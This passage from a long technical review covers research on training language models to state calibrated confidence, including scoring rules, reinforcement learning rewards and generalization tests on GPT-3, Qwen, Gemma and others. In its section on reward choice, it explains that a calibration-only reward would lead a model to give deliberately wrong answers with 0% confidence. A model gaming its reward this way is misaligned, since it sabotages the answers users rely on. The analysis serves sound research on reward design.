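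Lin and colleagues trained the indirect logit on the same questions and answers as the written confidence, but labeled each answer "True" or "False" according to whether it was correct. They minimized cross-entropy, which for two outcomes is the log loss used earlier to assess Mielke and colleagues' calibrator. The model can learn from these labels that one answer in a sub-task is more likely to be right than another, which it could not learn from the sub-task averages.

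The model writes its confidence as text for only one of the two trained signals. The signals also have different labels, and Lin and colleagues could not use their stopping rule for the indirect logit. Any of these differences could explain a gap between the signals' test scores.

Written confidence is more practical than either logit because it works for any system that outputs text, including those that consult outside sources and have no usable probability for their output. Users without technical knowledge can also ask for it directly.

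### Rewards based on a proper scoring rule

Lin and colleagues called their supervised training "less principled and flexible" than reinforcement learning with a reward based on a proper scoring rule. They used supervised training because it was easier to do through OpenAI's API and was an interesting test of generalization.

A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability minimizes the expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other number has a higher expected penalty. The Brier score and the log loss are strictly proper. The absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome is not proper. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.3 for stating 1, so a model trained on this rule would learn to exaggerate.

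In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, a program computes a reward for each, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. Here the reward depends only on the stated probability and whether the answer was right, so nobody has to construct a target probability.

The scoring rule, more than the reinforcement learning, makes this approach principled. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that when the correct label is known, training directly on the scoring rule reaches the same optimum without sampling noise. Lin and colleagues did this for the indirect logit, where the confidence is a probability inside the model that training can adjust smoothly. A written number is a choice among tokens, so researchers turn to reinforcement learning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that training through the text itself is inefficient, and proposes reading the confidence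 out of the model in a differentiable form.

### Labels first, then rewards

Recent work suggests that reinforcement learning benefits from a supervised stage much like Lin and colleagues'. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues examined three small open models that reason at length before answering. Before any calibration training, the models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and the confidences they stated for wrong answers were also clustered at a few high values.

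Reinforcement learning has trouble correcting this because it learns only from the numbers the model actually tries. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model writes confidence value i, uᵢ the expected reward for doing so, and J the average expected reward over all values. Wang and colleagues show that the slope used to adjust the model's raw score for value i is

πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

If the model almost never writes 20%, πᵢ is close to 0 and the adjustment is tiny, even when 20% would earn a much better reward. In experiments, reinforcement learning improved the average level of confidence but left the confidence values bunched together. After training, one model was 39 percentage points less accurate on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was less than 10 points lower.

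The supervised stage gives the model practice in writing the whole range of numbers. For each training question, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 responses and labeled each one with the average of the share of the 50 that were correct and that response's own score, which was 1 if correct and 0 if not. In Lin and colleagues' sub-task where right and wrong answers all had the label 19%, the same formula would label the correct rounding of 57368 about 60% and the wrong answers about 10%, while the average label would still be 19%.

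Wang and colleagues prove that when these labels replace the outcomes in any strictly proper scoring rule, the best prediction is still the true success rate on the question. The proof applies only to the labels as they were before the researchers balanced the data. It also assumes a loss on the stated number, whereas the fine-tuning used an ordinary loss on tokens, so evidence that the method works has to come from the experiments.

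Since 61% of the raw labels were exactly 0 or 1, the researchers drew 349 examples for each of 100 confidence values. They trained the model to state low confidence in wrong answers, but did not train it on the reasoning that led to those answers. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. All the training questions were about math, and each test column shows the average across eight benchmarks.

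| Calibration training | Mathematics: Brier score | Mathematics: AUROC | Other questions: Brier score | Other questions: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Supervised stage only | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.71 |

On questions outside mathematics, the supervised stage alone made the model better calibrated but worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Combining it with reinforcement learning gave the best result on every measure in the table. Adding the supervised stage to four other reinforcement learning methods also improved the average Brier score, binned error and AUROC in both groups of tests.

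The results on unfamiliar questions are still modest. Giving the average accuracy on those questions as the confidence for every answer would work out to a Brier score of about 0.25. This is a demanding baseline because nobody knows the average accuracy in advance, but reinforcement learning alone scored worse than it, and the combination scored only slightly better.

### The choice of reward

The reinforcement learning in the table uses a reward from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty for its stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being correct and the model states q, the expected reward is

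p − [p(1 − p) + (p − q)²] = p² − (p − q)².

The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be correct. Giving a worse answer to make its confidence easier to get right would therefore lower the expected reward.

A model rewarded for calibration alone has a reason to answer wrongly on purpose, because it can always earn the maximum reward by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues point out that log loss has the same problem even if the model also earns a point for a correct answer. An answer that is 50% likely to be correct, given with an honest confidence of 50%, has an expected reward of 0.5 − ln 2, or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

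Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs so that the model would often lack evidence. When they rewarded only correctness, the model was right 63% of the time, with a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, about what it would get by stating 100% for every answer. With the combined reward, accuracy was 62%, the Brier score 0.21 and the AUROC 0.69. The binned error fell from 0.37 to 0.03, but on six other datasets it was still 0.21.

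Damani and colleagues also tried a supervised warm-up in a separate experiment on mathematics, with less success than Wang and colleagues. The warm-up improved calibration on unfamiliar questions, but accuracy on them was 44%, compared with 51% without it. Damani and colleagues suspect that the model lost some of what it had learned. Their warm-up trained the model to imitate analyses of uncertainty written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, whereas Wang and colleagues kept the model's own reasoning. That might explain the difference in results, although the experiments also used different base models.

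Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used the same formula written out by case, with a reward of 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. On factual questions, the Brier score fell from 0.50 to 0.17 while accuracy stayed near 35%. Always stating 35% confidence would have scored about 0.23, so the model had learned more than its average accuracy. The share of its wrong answers given with confidence above 70% fell from 89% to 4%.

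Other researchers have changed what the reward takes into account. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a reward over a set of questions, because a Brier reward for a single answer pushes the stated number toward 1 or 0. Over many answers these pushes balance out at the true probability, so they add noise but not bias.

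The log loss is safe if the model can't change its answers to suit the reward. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) held the answers fixed in *Rewarding Doubt*, as Lin and colleagues had done, and rewarded only the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. They argue that supervised methods, including Lin and colleagues', can't be better than the confidence labels researchers construct. The p(1 − p) calculation supports this for sub-task averages, though early stopping may have let GPT-3 do somewhat better than its labels.

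After an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on TriviaQA, its binned error on held-out questions from that dataset fell from 0.35 to 0.02, and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. The benefit carried over unevenly to other subjects. Binned error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions but stayed at about 0.29 on commonsense questions, although AUROC on the commonsense questions rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

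## How well GPT-3's stated probabilities held on unfamiliar arithmetic

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on the Add-subtract questions, then tested it on two groups of questions that differed from the training set in both content and difficulty. Multiply-divide was somewhat harder for GPT-3 than the training questions, and Multi-answer was much easier.

New content tests whether the model can still assign higher probabilities to the answers that are more likely to be right, while a change in difficulty tests whether it can raise or lower its confidence overall. A model might rank its answers well on new questions and still state probabilities that are all far too low.

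Lin and colleagues note in slides on the study that the Multi-answer questions are not necessarily easier for calibration. In one example from the slides, the fine-tuned model names 518 as a number smaller than 621 and states 45% confidence. The answer is right, so the Brier penalty is (0.45 − 1)², or about 0.30.

### Scores on the two test groups

The table gives the main results for the stated numbers, the two signals based on token probabilities, and the constant baseline. Lower scores are better throughout.

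| Signal | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: binned error | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Multiply-divide: binned error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated numbers (fine-tuned) | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Answer logit (no training) | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Indirect logit (fine-tuned) | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant baseline | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

On Multi-answer, the stated numbers did much better than the other methods. Both logits were very underconfident. This is unsurprising for the answer logit because each question has many correct answers, but the indirect logit doesn't have that problem. Lin and colleagues think the indirect logit probably did badly because overfitting was harder to avoid without the early stopping they used for the stated numbers.

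On Multiply-divide, GPT-3's stated probabilities had the worst Brier score and the worst binned error. They differed from actual accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points, more than twice the constant baseline's 8.5. The answer logit, which required no training, had the best Brier score, and the indirect logit had the lowest binned error.

GPT-3's stated probabilities have a lower (better) Brier score on Multiply-divide than on Multi-answer, even though they did worse on Multiply-divide relative to every alternative. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because part of a Brier score depends only on how often the answers are right.

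### The accuracy behind the scores

The constant baseline's Brier score and binned error are enough to work out GPT-3's accuracy on a test set. If a is that accuracy and c is the constant, which is GPT-3's accuracy on the training set, then the Brier score is a(1 − a) + (a − c)² and the binned error is the difference between a and c. Subtracting the square of the binned error from the Brier score leaves a(1 − a).

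For Multi-answer, this gives 0.341 − 0.311² = 0.244, so a is about 0.57 or 0.43. For Multiply-divide, it gives 0.153 − 0.085² = 0.146, so a is about 0.18 or 0.82. GPT-3 did better on Multi-answer than in training and worse on Multiply-divide. Only accuracies of about 57% on Multi-answer and 18% on Multiply-divide fit this pattern and imply the same training accuracy, about 26%. The scores from a second experiment, described below, lead to the same three accuracies.

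These averages differ from the median accuracies across sub-tasks (21% for Add-subtract and 65% for Multi-answer) because extreme values affect an average more than a median. GPT-3 got almost everything wrong in many of the training sub-tasks, but its successes in the easier ones raise the average to 26%.

The quantity a(1 − a) is also the best Brier score a model could get by giving every answer in a test set the same probability. It is 0.244 for Multi-answer and 0.146 for Multiply-divide. This is a harder standard than the paper's baseline, which a model can beat on Multi-answer just by being more confident in general. To beat 0.244, it must also tend to give right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones.

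The stated numbers pass this test on Multi-answer, with a score of 0.220, but fail it on Multiply-divide, where their score of 0.155 is no better than the paper's baseline of 0.153. Both logits comfortably beat 0.146.

### Separating right from wrong answers

The Brier score penalizes miscalibration as well as uninformative probabilities, so GPT-3's stated probabilities on Multiply-divide could still have been informative even though they scored worse than 0.146. The binned calibration error gives a minimum for the miscalibration penalty.

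If a group of answers has an average confidence of 0.4 and an accuracy of 0.6, adding 0.2 to every confidence would lower the group's Brier score by 0.2², or 0.04. Correcting every group this way would lower the overall score by the average of the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. That average is at least the square of the binned error, which is the average gap. For the stated numbers on Multi-answer, the correction would therefore lower the score by at least 0.164² = 0.027, to 0.193 or less. The next table applies this calculation to each signal.

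| Signal | Multi-answer: Brier score after correction, at most | Multiply-divide: Brier score after correction, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Stated numbers | 0.193 | 0.119 |
| Answer logit | 0.260 | 0.095 |
| Indirect logit | 0.190 | 0.112 |
| Best possible constant | 0.244 | 0.146 |

These figures can't be used to rank the signals, because each is only an upper limit. The correction also uses the test outcomes, so nobody could apply it in advance. But with the correction, the stated probabilities have a much lower error than the best constant on both test sets, so the original scores of 0.220 and 0.155 understate how well the model separated right answers from wrong ones.

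The indirect logit and the stated numbers have almost the same limit on Multi-answer, although the indirect logit's original score was far worse. Its probabilities evidently contained a good deal of information about which answers were right but were much too low. The stated numbers' large advantage on Multi-answer therefore seems to come mainly from a better overall level of confidence.

That level was still too low. Accuracy on Multi-answer was about 57% and the binned error was 0.164, so the average stated confidence must have been at least 41%. The training labels averaged about 26%, so the model needed to raise its average confidence by about 31 percentage points. It achieved at least about 15 points of that rise without seeing any labeled Multi-answer questions.

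Lin and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores. Multi-answer has only 16 sub-tasks, many of them closely related, so a few kinds of question could account for much of the gap between 0.220 and 0.244.

### Words in place of numbers

The version of GPT-3 that wrote one of five labels instead of a percentage had Brier scores of 0.290 on Multi-answer and 0.127 on Multiply-divide, with binned errors of 0.240 and 0.106. These results favor percentages on Multi-answer and labels on Multiply-divide, and on each set only the favored format beat the best constant. Lin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two formats perform similarly.

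A caption in the paper describes the stated confidence as better calibrated on Multiply-divide than on Multi-answer. This is true of confidence stated in words but not of confidence stated in numbers, which had a binned error of 0.190 on Multiply-divide and 0.164 on Multi-answer.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the model lost useful detail by giving only its most likely confidence. They replaced it with an average of the possible confidences, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. A model split evenly between labels worth 70% and 50% would get 60%. For confidence stated in words, this improved the Brier score on Multi-answer from 0.290 to 0.260 but left it at 0.127 on Multiply-divide. Scores for confidence stated as numbers hardly changed, at 0.215 on Multi-answer and 0.150 on Multiply-divide. The binned error for numbers on Multiply-divide stayed at 0.19, so using only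 the most likely number can't have caused the error there.

### Training on the harder questions

In the second experiment, Lin and colleagues swapped Add-subtract and Multiply-divide, training GPT-3 on Multiply-divide and testing it on Add-subtract and Multi-answer. The model's accuracy was about 18% in training, 26% on Add-subtract and 57% on Multi-answer. To be calibrated, it had to raise its confidence slightly for Add-subtract and much more for Multi-answer.

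| Signal | Add-subtract: Brier score | Add-subtract: binned error | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: binned error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated numbers (fine-tuned) | 0.170 | 0.099 | 0.363 | 0.407 |
| Stated words (fine-tuned) | 0.164 | 0.068 | 0.305 | 0.302 |
| Answer logit (no training) | 0.155 | 0.143 | 0.374 | 0.337 |
| Indirect logit (fine-tuned) | 0.173 | 0.150 | 0.439 | 0.499 |
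| Constant baseline | 0.201 | 0.085 | 0.401 | 0.395 |

The small change in difficulty did little to worsen GPT-3's stated confidence. On Add-subtract, both forms of stated confidence beat the best possible constant, which would score about 0.194. Confidence stated in words also had the lowest binned error of any signal.

On Multi-answer, the stated numbers were off by an average of 41 percentage points, slightly more than the constant was. Their Brier score of 0.363 was better than the constant's 0.401 but much worse than 0.244. One reason, according to Lin and colleagues, is that GPT-3 is so poor at multiplication and division that the new training set had few labels above 50%, while most Multi-answer tasks needed them.

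The model also seemed to write only percentages that it had seen as labels, which would make the shortage of high labels more harmful. Suppose the highest number it can write is 50%. Even if it can identify answers with a 90% chance of being right, stating 50% for them gives an expected Brier score of 0.09 + 0.4² = 0.25, compared with 0.09 for stating 90%.

The scores are consistent with this explanation. Correcting each group's average confidence would lower the stated numbers' Brier score to at most 0.363 − 0.407² = 0.197. The corresponding upper bound was almost the same, 0.193, when the model had trained on Add-subtract. The new training set therefore mainly made the level of confidence less accurate, and the stated numbers apparently still separated the Multi-answer answers that were more likely to be right from those that were less likely.

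### Was the model "moderately calibrated"?

Lin and colleagues conclude that the model "remains moderately calibrated under a substantial distribution shift". This fairly describes the main result on Multi-answer, because the change in difficulty was large and the model's stated probabilities had about half the binned error of the constant baseline.

GPT-3's stated probabilities were poorly calibrated on Multiply-divide. An average gap of 19 points is large when only about 18% of the answers are right, and always stating the training average would have halved it. Lin and colleagues point out that difficulty changed little between training and this test, so that constant should have a very low binned error. This explains why the constant was hard to beat, but not why the model was calibrated worse here than on Multi-answer, where difficulty changed much more.

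"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" also reports that the stated probabilities generalized "reasonably well" in the swapped experiment and outperformed the other methods on Multi-answer. The first claim fits the Add-subtract result but not the binned error of 0.407. The second is true on both Brier score and binned error when GPT-3 stated its confidence in words. When it stated its confidence in numbers, it narrowly beat the answer logit on Brier score (0.363 to 0.374) but did worse than both the answer logit and the constant baseline on binned error.

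Elsewhere in the paper, Lin and colleagues say that the stated confidence "overfits to training" and is much better calibrated on familiar kinds of question. This description fits the results better, because the model kept some ability to tell good answers from bad ones, but its overall confidence stayed too close to the level it had learned in training.

Every question was still a short arithmetic problem, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that content and format changed little. They left other subjects, such as history and biology, to future work, along with chat, long answers, forecasting and models other than GPT-3.

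### A later test across subjects

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) examined whether fine-tuned uncertainty communication carries over to other subjects. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on one of three datasets and tested it on the others. MMLU-Pro has college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including some mathematics. GSM8K has school-level math word problems, and TriviaQA is the quiz collection that Mielke and colleagues used.

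Their labels varied from question to question, unlike Lin and colleagues' sub-task averages. They sampled ten answers to each question and counted how many matched the most common one. The label was how often the most common answer was right on questions with the same level of agreement. For example, eight matching answers out of ten might give a label of only 35%.

The researchers also added random noise of up to 5 percentage points to each label so that the model wouldn't just learn a short list of numbers. With noise, the model trained on TriviaQA wrote 81 different confidence values, compared with 12 without it. The average binned error across the three datasets barely changed, at 0.04 with noise and 0.05 without. Using few values therefore does little harm if they cover the range the questions require, but the labels from Multiply-divide didn't cover that range.

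The table shows results on subjects missing from training. The last column is a baseline calculated from the published accuracies. It is the binned error of a constant equal to the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's most common answers on the training dataset.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, before and after | Binned error, before and after | Binned error of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | 0.53, 0.61 | 0.75, 0.16 | 0.12 |
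| MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | 0.75, 0.78 | 0.41, 0.04 | 0.18 |
| GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | 0.52, 0.62 | 0.61, 0.08 | 0.03 |
| GSM8K | TriviaQA | 0.75, 0.71 | 0.41, 0.10 | 0.28 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro | 0.53, 0.55 | 0.61, 0.20 | 0.30 |
| TriviaQA | GSM8K | 0.53, 0.63 | 0.75, 0.38 | 0.50 |

The binned error fell in every case, often by a lot, but any training that made the model much less confident would have achieved much of this improvement. Before training, the model usually stated a confidence of 85% to 95%. The researchers had also removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed, which lowered the accuracy of the most common answer on GSM8K from 46% to 23%.

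The trained model beat the constant baseline in four of the six cases. It did worse in the two between MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, where accuracy was similarly low on both datasets. In Lin and colleagues' work, GPT-3's stated probabilities also clearly beat the constant when difficulty changed a lot, but had a higher binned error than the constant when difficulty changed little.

The model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones carried over less well. Training on GSM8K raised AUROC on that dataset to 0.76, but training on either of the other datasets raised it only to 0.61 or 0.63. Training on GSM8K also made the model slightly worse at this on TriviaQA.

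Training on TriviaQA also lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 21% to 6%, so some of the remaining binned error of 0.38 probably comes from worse answers. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping GPT-3's original answers.

Steyvers and colleagues also trained the model on all three datasets together and tested it on three others. They left the easier questions in the test datasets. Binned error fell from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical questions and from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal ones. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it rose from 0.10 to 0.18, even though AUROC improved from 0.67 to 0.73. A likely reason is that the model was underconfident, as on Multi-answer, because it got 78% of the TruthfulQA questions right but only about a third of those in training. Binned error on TruthfulQA also rose, from 0.08 to 0.18, when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama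 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta.

In a separate version of the training, the model learned to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. This didn't improve the percentages it stated on the medical, legal and misconception questions, and training on percentages didn't improve its choices. Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks together improved both. Compared with training on percentages alone, it lowered binned error from 0.18 to 0.15 on medical questions, from 0.20 to 0.15 on legal questions and from 0.18 to 0.13 on TruthfulQA.

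The choice of training set also mattered in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), which used reinforcement learning instead of labels. Training on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, improved a model's confidence estimates on medical cases, but training on medical cases didn't help with HotpotQA. The paper suggests that the two kinds of question differ in how complex their reasoning is. Lin and colleagues' swapped experiment raises a simpler possibility, worth checking first, that the training set had too few examples at the confidence levels the test required.

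## What GPT-3 had learned

Fine-tuned GPT-3 often stated the wrong overall level of confidence on unfamiliar arithmetic, but its confidence still partly separated right answers from wrong ones. Lin and colleagues considered three explanations for this. GPT-3 might have been turning the probabilities of its answer tokens into text, applying simple rules such as "large numbers are hard", or using information it already represented before fine-tuning. They favored the last.

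### Token probabilities

If GPT-3 were only reading out its token probabilities, its written confidence should do well and badly on the same tasks as the answer logit. Lin and colleagues report two results that suggest otherwise. On Multi-answer, the written numbers had a better Brier score (0.220) than the answer logit (0.374). On Multiply-divide, the two signals' Brier scores across sub-tasks were only moderately correlated, though they give no coefficient in the text. By contrast, the scores for confidence written as numbers and as words were highly correlated.

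The correlation is weak evidence because it compares the signals' scores rather than their predictions. Suppose the answer logit gives 0.5 on one sub-task and 0.1 on another, and both match GPT-3's accuracy. The logit's expected Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09. A model that converted those values to 60% and 55% would be using only the logit, but its expected scores would be 0.26 and 0.29. The logit has its lower (better) score on the second sub-task and the converted version has its lower score on the first, even though they contain the same information.

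The Multi-answer comparison has a different problem because only the written confidence was trained. GPT-3 could have learned to convert low token probabilities into higher percentages. A fairer test would fit a correction curve to the answer logit on the training questions, as Chaudhry and colleagues later did for Gemini's self-ratings, and then apply that curve to Multi-answer.

The Multiply-divide results are better evidence that GPT-3 did not simply copy its token probabilities. The answer logit scored 0.104 on that set and the stated numbers scored 0.155, where lower is better, so copying would have improved GPT-3's score. It may still have used the probabilities in part.

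A study of a newer model also suggests that stated confidence reflects more than token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) prompted Google's Gemma 3 27B to rate its answers to trivia questions. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) just after the answer explained 38%. Not all of the additional information was useful, since token probabilities were slightly better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71).

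### Rules based on how a question looks

GPT-3 could also have learned which kinds of questions it usually gets wrong. To test this, Lin and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that outputs a probability, on the same Add-subtract labels. Its inputs were the number of digits in the question's integers, the operator (such as "+" or "round to nearest 10") and the number format, but not GPT-3's answers.

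They report that fine-tuned GPT-3 beat the regression on both test groups, but they don't say that the GPT-3 scores in their table come from the version that expressed confidence as arbitrary names such as "sam" and "dan". Their main results use the version that wrote percentages. The table below includes both versions and a probe described in the next part.

| Signal | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: binned error | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Multiply-divide: binned error |
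|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, stated as names | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| GPT-3, stated as numbers | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Regression on surface features | 0.297 | 0.312 | 0.177 | 0.185 |
| Linear probe on an embedding | 0.312 | 0.301 | 0.140 | 0.142 |

With names, GPT-3's Brier score was better than the regression's by 0.050 on Multiply-divide but by only 0.007 on Multi-answer. With numbers, its lead was 0.022 on Multiply-divide, where the regression had a slightly lower binned error, and 0.077 on Multi-answer. The conclusion holds for both versions of GPT-3, since each had a better Brier score than the regression on both test groups, but neither had a large lead on both.

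The regression was also a weak baseline. On Multiply-divide, its Brier score of 0.177 was worse than the 0.153 from always stating the average training accuracy. The training questions contain none of the operators in Multiply-divide, so the regression presumably had no basis for treating multiplication as harder than addition. GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of text about arithmetic and could have used a better rule, such as "long multiplication is hard", without using any information about its own answers.

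Much of the regression's error on Multi-answer came from the overall level of its predictions. The earlier correction, which adjusts each group's average confidence to match its accuracy, would lower the regression's Brier score to at most 0.297 − 0.312² = 0.200. The corresponding limit for GPT-3's stated numbers is 0.193. On Multiply-divide, the limits are 0.143 for the regression and 0.119 for the stated numbers, compared with 0.146 for the best constant. If these limits are evidence that GPT-3 was better than simple rules at telling which answers were right, they are evidence only for Multiply-divide.

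A stricter test would have compared GPT-3's written confidence with the best possible rule based on digit count, operator and format. These features essentially define a sub-task, so any such rule gives every answer in a sub-task about the same probability, and the best one would state GPT-3's true accuracy on each test sub-task. Beating that rule would have shown that GPT-3 distinguished between answers within sub-tasks, which no combination of these surface features could do. Lin and colleagues don't report this comparison.

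### Features from before fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues prefer the explanation that GPT-3 already had internal features related to whether its answers were right, and that fine-tuning taught it to express them. They call these features "latent" because GPT-3 was poorly calibrated before fine-tuning and so evidently wasn't using them to state its confidence. They describe the evidence as tentative.

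Part of the evidence comes from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces to represent text. Lin and colleagues obtained an embedding for each question together with GPT-3's answer, then trained a linear probe to predict whether the answer was correct from a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. Because a probe this simple can do little computation, its success suggests that the embedding already contained information about the answer's correctness in an accessible form.

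On Multiply-divide, the probe's Brier score was 0.140, a little better than the best constant's 0.146. Lin and colleagues note that the probe did worse than fine-tuned GPT-3. That is true of the version with names, but the version with numbers did worse than the probe, scoring 0.155. On Multi-answer, the probe scored 0.312, worse than the regression on surface features. The probe therefore supports their explanation on only one of the two test groups, and by a small margin.

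The embeddings also came from a different model, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to represent texts with similar meanings with similar numbers. Lin and colleagues expect the original GPT-3 would give similar results, but couldn't check this through OpenAI's embedding service.

They also trained a projection that reduced each Multiply-divide embedding to two dimensions. After five passes through the data, a straight line separated right and wrong answers reasonably well. This again shows that training can extract information about correctness from the embeddings, but an embedding of a question and answer also reflects the size of the numbers and the operation. The probe and the projection could have used those instead of anything specific to GPT-3's answer. Mielke and colleagues showed that this kind of information can help predict a model's errors, since BERT predicted BlenderBot's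 from the words alone.

Finding information in a model also doesn't show that the model uses it. At several points in the text, Kumaran and colleagues could predict both correctness and stated confidence from Gemma's activations, but changing the activations there had no effect on the confidence Gemma stated. Lin and colleagues only read information from embeddings and did not alter GPT-3's activations.

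### Learning from 50 examples

The more persuasive evidence came from prompting GPT-3 without fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues gave it 1 to 50 examples from the training set, each with a question, GPT-3's answer and a confidence. They drew new examples at random for each test question because GPT-3 tended to copy the most recent confidence when the examples stayed the same.

GPT-3 was visibly miscalibrated with few examples but began to improve at 25. With 50, its calibration curves on both test groups were close to those of the fine-tuned model, which was trained on about 2,700 examples. Lin and colleagues argue that 50 examples cover too little of the range of questions for GPT-3 to have learned new features that generalize to new kinds of arithmetic. More plausibly, it learned from the examples which of its existing features to use.

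The comparison somewhat favors prompting. Lin and colleagues scored the prompted model on a weighted average of its five most probable confidence tokens, whereas the fine-tuned model had to write its single most likely choice. They say that averaging is less in the spirit of verbalized probability and that it matters more when there are few examples. They report these results only as curves, so the size of the remaining gap is unclear.

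The argument that GPT-3 was using existing features still seems broadly right to me, but it doesn't establish which features those were. A math teacher who had never seen GPT-3's work could read 50 questions with GPT-3's success rates, then probably make decent estimates for new questions by judging how hard each one is. GPT-3 could have done the same, using a general sense of difficulty learned from its training text. That would be an existing feature, but it would describe the question rather than GPT-3's uncertainty about its answer.

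### The same question with a different answer

Researchers could separate these possibilities by keeping the question fixed and changing the answer. For example, they could show the fine-tuned model 952 − 55 with the correct answer 897, then with the wrong answer 997. If the model's stated confidence depended only on the difficulty of the question, it would be the same both times.

Lin and colleagues paired each question only with GPT-3's own answer, so their experiments can't show whether the model was "sensitive to uncertainty in its own answers", as their abstract claims, or sensitive only to the questions. The labels were sub-task averages, so training on them would have done little to make GPT-3 take the answers into account, although the stopping rule could have favored a model that did.

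Later studies have run versions of this test on other models. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, sampled up to 30 answers to each question from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each answer, they recorded the probability the model gave to each possible confidence rating. They compared these distributions for each pair of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergences were concentrated near 0, with a long tail of larger values, so changing the answer usually made little difference to the stated confidence. Seo and colleagues call this answer-independence and argue that it is a primary cause of overconfidence.

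Some of the sampled answers may have been rewordings of the same claim, which should receive equal confidence. But these models' confidence was also nearly useless for identifying correct answers. Gemma's AUROC was 0.53 on TriviaQA, and telling it to consider its own answer raised this only to 0.54.

Seo and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same TriviaQA question, rewarding them for being more confident in the right answer. Gemma's AUROC rose to 0.77 on TriviaQA, and its binned error fell from 0.22 to 0.06. AUROC also rose on two kinds of question missing from training, from 0.50 to 0.66 for the exam questions in MMLU and from 0.51 to 0.58 for the logic problems in LogiQA.

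Such gains can also come from training without pairs. ConfTuner, which trains the confidence ratings on a form of the Brier score, reached a higher AUROC than ADVICE with Gemma on all three datasets, but a lower one with Llama. The improvement therefore doesn't prove that answer-independence was the main cause of the original overconfidence.

Multiple-choice questions provide another test, because a model's confidence in the options should add up to 100% when exactly one is right. A model that ignored the answer and stated 75% for each of four options would have a total of 300%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented each option either as the model's own answer or as the user's. The average total across models was about 198% to 315% for the model's own answers and about 135% to 243% for the user's, depending on the measure of confidence. The models'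 confidence thus depended partly on who had supposedly given the answer, which doesn't affect whether it is correct.

Kumaran and colleagues found that the confidence Gemma 3 27B states does depend on its answer. When they replaced the internal representation of the answer's tokens with an average over other questions, high confidence fell to the lowest level. In another experiment, they stopped the first token after the answer from drawing on the answer's tokens. This changed the stated confidence in about 20% of cases, compared with about 10% for a control. They conclude that the model computes its confidence as it finishes the answer and retrieves it when asked.

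These results are compatible with answer-independence if a model's confidence depends on having a plausible answer but not on whether that answer is true. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) supports this reading with tests on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. Replacing the model's wrong answer with the correct one changed its confidence about as much as replacing it with another plausible wrong answer. However, the tests covered only this model, and Gemma 3 27B's AUROC of 0.71 shows that some models' confidence is at least partly related to correctness.

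### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

A model may contain information about its accuracy without using it when it states a confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for representations of accuracy and stated confidence inside models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three open families. They used one prompt to have the models solve problems, and measured how often each model was right over 50 attempts at the same question. They used a separate prompt to have the models rate their confidence without solving the problem.

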